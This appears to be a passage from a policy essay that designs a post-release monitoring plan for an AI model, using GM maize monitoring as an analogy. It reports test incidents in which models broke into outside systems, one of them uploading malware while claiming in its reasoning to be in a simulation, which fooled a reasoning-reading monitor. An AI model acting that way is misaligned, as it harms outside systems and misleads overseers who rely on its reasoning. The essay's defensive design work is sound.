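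Using two stages also saves computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for AI models, reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. In a later version, a simple probe reads the model's internal signals in every conversation and sends only suspicious ones for closer checking. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, and over one month the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar results, with two stages achieving most of a language model's accuracy for little more computing than the probe alone uses.

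The weakness is that the strong model never examines the conversations that the initial screen discards. The screen that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and no later stage could have found the rest. The monthly sample of 3.3 million avoids this problem because it goes directly to the strong model.

The choice of records to search also matters. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident in those tests. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first search missed an incident because it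 left out the tests where it occurred, much as the maize company learned little about resistance in 2014 because it collected no insects from north-eastern Spain.

### Random samples, complaints and planted cases

Random sampling suits harms that are fairly common and that users may not recognise, such as the model confirming their delusions. Complaints would be a poor guide to these harms, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. These conversations also became more common in user feedback during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had changed or different people were giving feedback. A random sample of all conversations does not depend on who gives feedback, though the mix of users can still change.

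Sampling triggered by complaints works well for harms that people notice and that cluster around one subject. Suppose a few users complain that the model told them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If this happens in one conversation in a million, a random search needs 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding a case. But if one conversation in 500 concerns prescriptions, and all the cases are among those, the rate there is one in 2,000, and searching about 6,000 of them is enough. American regulators adopted the same approach in 2016, when they told companies to investigate damaged fields instead of sampling rootworms at random.

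Planted cases are useful for harms so severe that nobody should wait for a real case, such as help with a biological weapon. They test whether the monitoring works but don't measure how often the harm occurs. If an independent monitor plants 200 cases and the screening catches 180, the true catch rate is probably between 85% and 93%. Nobody tested MON 810's complaint system this way, which is partly why EFSA still could not judge the system after two decades.

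Planted cases can also reveal that monitoring is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use disabled both the filters and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. One planted case a week on those platforms would probably have exposed the fault within days. The developer's independent monitor therefore plants cases on every route to the model, including contractors' tools and partners' clouds.

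### Channels for unpredicted harms

The developer needs people as well as classifiers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The plan has four channels:

- A reporting form open to anyone, with or without an account, because Spanish farmers' complaints covered little beyond their own crops. It gives examples of what to report, since farmers never learned how much damage was "higher than expected".
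- A weekly reading of 500 groups of similar conversations (assumed), chosen at random from a tool like Clio. The analysts have no list of harms to look for.
- A monthly search of research papers, public forums and incident databases. The search terms name harms and settings as well as the product, because the maize company's terms left out teosinte.
- A public list of warnings from outsiders. The developer must investigate each one or explain its refusal within 30 days, because EFSA waited years for one question about a weed.

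The maize questionnaire treated rare answers as noise. To avoid this, staff follow up every credible report of serious harm, even if it is the only one. *The Watchtower Imperative* similarly recommends escalating by severity instead of by the number of reports. The form also accepts reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect these routinely, but that AI has no widely used system for it.

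### Harms that no single conversation shows

Some harms will not appear in any of these samples because they build up over months. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow a user who gradually stopped making decisions alone. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of the invented model's users would be 150,000 people, but a week of messages cannot show whether they have fewer friends than a year ago.

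The plan therefore pays a survey organisation to interview 10,000 people every three months, half of them users of the model and half not. It asks about sleep, friendships and how well they manage without a chatbot. If 2% of non-users and 3% of users reported serious difficulty, the survey would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If only 2.2% of users did, the chance would fall to about 10%, even though the extra 0.2% would mean 200,000 more users in serious difficulty. Users also differ from non-users in other ways, so analysts should compare how each person's answers change over time.

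Measuring effects on jobs requires data from even further outside the developer. If a firm hires fewer translators because its managers use the model, every conversation may still look harmless. Stein and colleagues recommend linking usage data with economic data, so the developer gives the national statistics office its usage by industry and region every three months. The office can then check whether employment falls faster where use grows faster. Spanish pollinator surveys had no comparable record of where people were using the product being monitored. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of one developer's model, and regions that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so a public body should do it for the whole AI industry.

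### A baseline before release

Before the release, the invented developer scores 1 million conversations with the previous version and stores them with personal details removed. Whenever it changes its classifier, it scores them again, for about $50,000, to separate a change in the model from a change in the measurement. The maize company could not do this reliably because it had replaced its laboratory strain of corn borers several times. OpenAI warns that its own figures may not be comparable over time because its definitions and tools keep changing.

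There are no real conversations with the new version yet, and rare failures are hard to provoke. If the model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in a million attempts, testers would have to ask millions of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a shortcut based on importance sampling. Testers take answers from a less safe model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

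*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the estimated probability of a harmful answer and *n* is the number of answers. For each answer *x*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, *P* is the probability that the real model would give it, and *Q* is the probability that the unsafe model would. An answer that the unsafe model gives 500,000 times as often as the real model counts as one 500,000th of a case. Like an F2 screen for corn borers, the method makes a rare event common and then calculates its original frequency. It works only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the real one, and it does not measure how often users send such prompts.

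The survey organisation also completes its first interviews before the release. People already use chatbots, so the survey can measure only further changes from this baseline. A late baseline is still useful, as the 1999 count of milkweed in Iowa showed.

For the first two weeks, the developer gives the new version to a random 5% of users and keeps everyone else on the old one. The users on the old version serve as the comparison, as an unmodified field would for a modified crop. The 5% would produce about 17.5 million conversations a week, more than enough for both samples.

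### Data access and funding

The regulator appoints an independent monitor, who can order searches of the logs and receives the totals within five working days. The developer may not delay results to publish them first. In January 2017, EFSA's GMO Panel asked Monsanto for its pooled analysis of ten years of farmer questionnaires. According to the *Annual post-market environmental monitoring (PMEM) report*, the company replied that it intended to publish the analysis in a scientific journal. It appeared there in April 2020, more than three years after the request.

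AI developers have begun to open their data to outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) described a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. However, Anthropic chose the groups, and a monitor's access to data should not depend on the developer's invitation.

The developer keeps full logs for a year (an assumed figure) so that investigators can still examine them if a problem is discovered late. Much of the StarLink maize had disappeared before anyone tested for it. Keeping the logs longer would help investigators but expose users to more risk from leaks, so after a year the developer keeps only the stored samples.

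The developer pays for its own searches because it controls the systems. Screening costs $20 million a year if it adds 1% to the cost of running the model. The samples and human reviewers add about $9 million. A levy of 0.1% of sales raises another $10 million for the monitor, the survey and a reserve, so that the developer does not control the people who check its work. The total is about 0.4% of sales. The real cost could be several times higher, because a full plan would cover more than two harms.

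### Reporting dates

EFSA published its assessment of MON 810's 2024 season in August 2026, after farmers had sown two more crops. This plan therefore schedules the developer's reports around the model's release. The dates below assume that the release begins on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer sends the regulator its plan, the baseline and the results of planted tests |
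| 1 March | A random 5% of users receive the new version |
| 12 March | The developer reports the first samples, and the monitor adds its comments |
| 15 March | Everyone receives the new version, unless a trigger is active |
| 15th of each month | The developer sends a brief report on the previous month |
| 1 September | The developer publishes a full report, including the survey |
| 1 October | The monitor publishes its review, with a deadline for each correction |

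Developers must report serious incidents by separate legal deadlines, without waiting for these dates. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register in which developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, including a summary of their monitoring. The full reports could supply that summary.

### Graded responses

The company that sells MON 810 still has no agreed remedies for suspected resistance, so the invented developer fixes its responses before the release.

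| Response | Cyberattacks | Delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and tell the regulator the same day | Seven confirmed cases in a monthly sample | 900 cases in a weekly sample |
| Restrict | Twelve cases, one attack that does serious damage, or no explanation after seven days: allow security work only for verified customers | 900 cases two weeks running: send conversations with signs of delusion to the previous version |
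| Restore the previous version for everyone | A new sample still reaches seven | The next weekly sample still reaches 900 |

The restriction for delusions is realistic, since OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. Restoring the old version makes sense only if that version did better on the same measure, which is another reason to keep the baseline. The developer also suspends attackers' accounts as soon as it confirms a case, without waiting for a trigger.

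The monitor counts the cases, and the developer cannot postpone a response by disputing the count, as Monsanto did with the evidence from Iowa.

### When to scale back

The developer may ask to reduce a part of the plan once a year and two major releases have passed without a trigger. It must show that the part caught at least 80% of planted cases and state what a smaller version could still detect. The monitor must agree in writing, because the maize company stopped asking farmers about wildlife without any such test. The developer must restore the full version whenever it makes a major release or adds a tool that lets the model act outside the conversation, or if the number of users grows by half.

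Some savings would not be worthwhile. Sampling for delusions every month instead of every week would save about $3 million a year. But if the rate then rose by a quarter, adding 10,000 cases a day, the developer might discover the rise three weeks later than it would with weekly sampling, and about 210,000 more cases would occur in that time. Cutting the weekly reading of conversation groups would be more sensible, provided a year of it had found nothing that the other channels missed.

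### Changes for open weights

If the developer published the model's weights, it would have no logs from copies running on other people's computers. Suppose cooperating cloud companies handled 60% of all use. They could run the same samples, but a clean result would apply only to their customers, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to run the model elsewhere.

Before publishing, the developer would therefore complete the staged release and the test without safeguards described earlier. We assume three months as a hosted service.

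After publication, the monitor would download the 50 most popular modified versions of the model every three months (assumed) and repeat the tests on them. Spanish researchers similarly had to test hybrids of teosinte and MON 810 maize as well as the maize itself. Surveys, police records and reports from victims would matter more than before.

### Changes for agents

An agent that acts on other people's systems can harm someone who has never used the model. The developer should therefore count tasks and actions instead of conversations, and website owners need a way to report what an agent did. Stein and colleagues suggest that agents carry an identifier showing which developer is responsible. Without one, a website owner may be unable to connect an agent's actions with its developer, just as the Philadelphia police had no reason to connect a false tip from Claude with Anthropic.

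A weekly sample is also too slow when a single action can do damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI checks all tool use by its Astra model in products for outside customers and says this takes significant computing power.

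The monitor must judge the agent's actions as well as its explanations. In one of the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that read this reasoning, the monitor accepted the explanation and missed the attack. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. The plan would therefore also use network traffic records, and its planted cases would include decoy websites owned by the independent monitor.

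All four incidents happened during Anthropic's own tests, so the plan has to cover the developer's agents as well as its customers'. It also has to assign someone to read the records. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, US lawmakers asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from these tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

### A checklist for judging another plan

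A regulator or a large customer can put these questions to any developer. Most good answers contain a number, a name or a date.

1. What result would show that the developer's safety claim is wrong?
2. What is the smallest rate or change that each tool can detect, separately for each important group of users?
3. What share of planted cases did the monitoring catch, and who planted them?
4. Which routes to the model does nobody monitor, including contractors, partners and the developer's own tests?
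5. Who reads the logs, and how long does the developer keep them?
6. Can someone without an account report a harm, and who follows up a single serious report?
7. Which data come from outside the conversations, and did anyone collect them before the release?
8. Who besides the developer can order a search and publish the result?
9. What happens, and how soon, if the monitoring reaches a trigger and the developer disagrees?
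10. What must the developer prove before it drops part of the plan?
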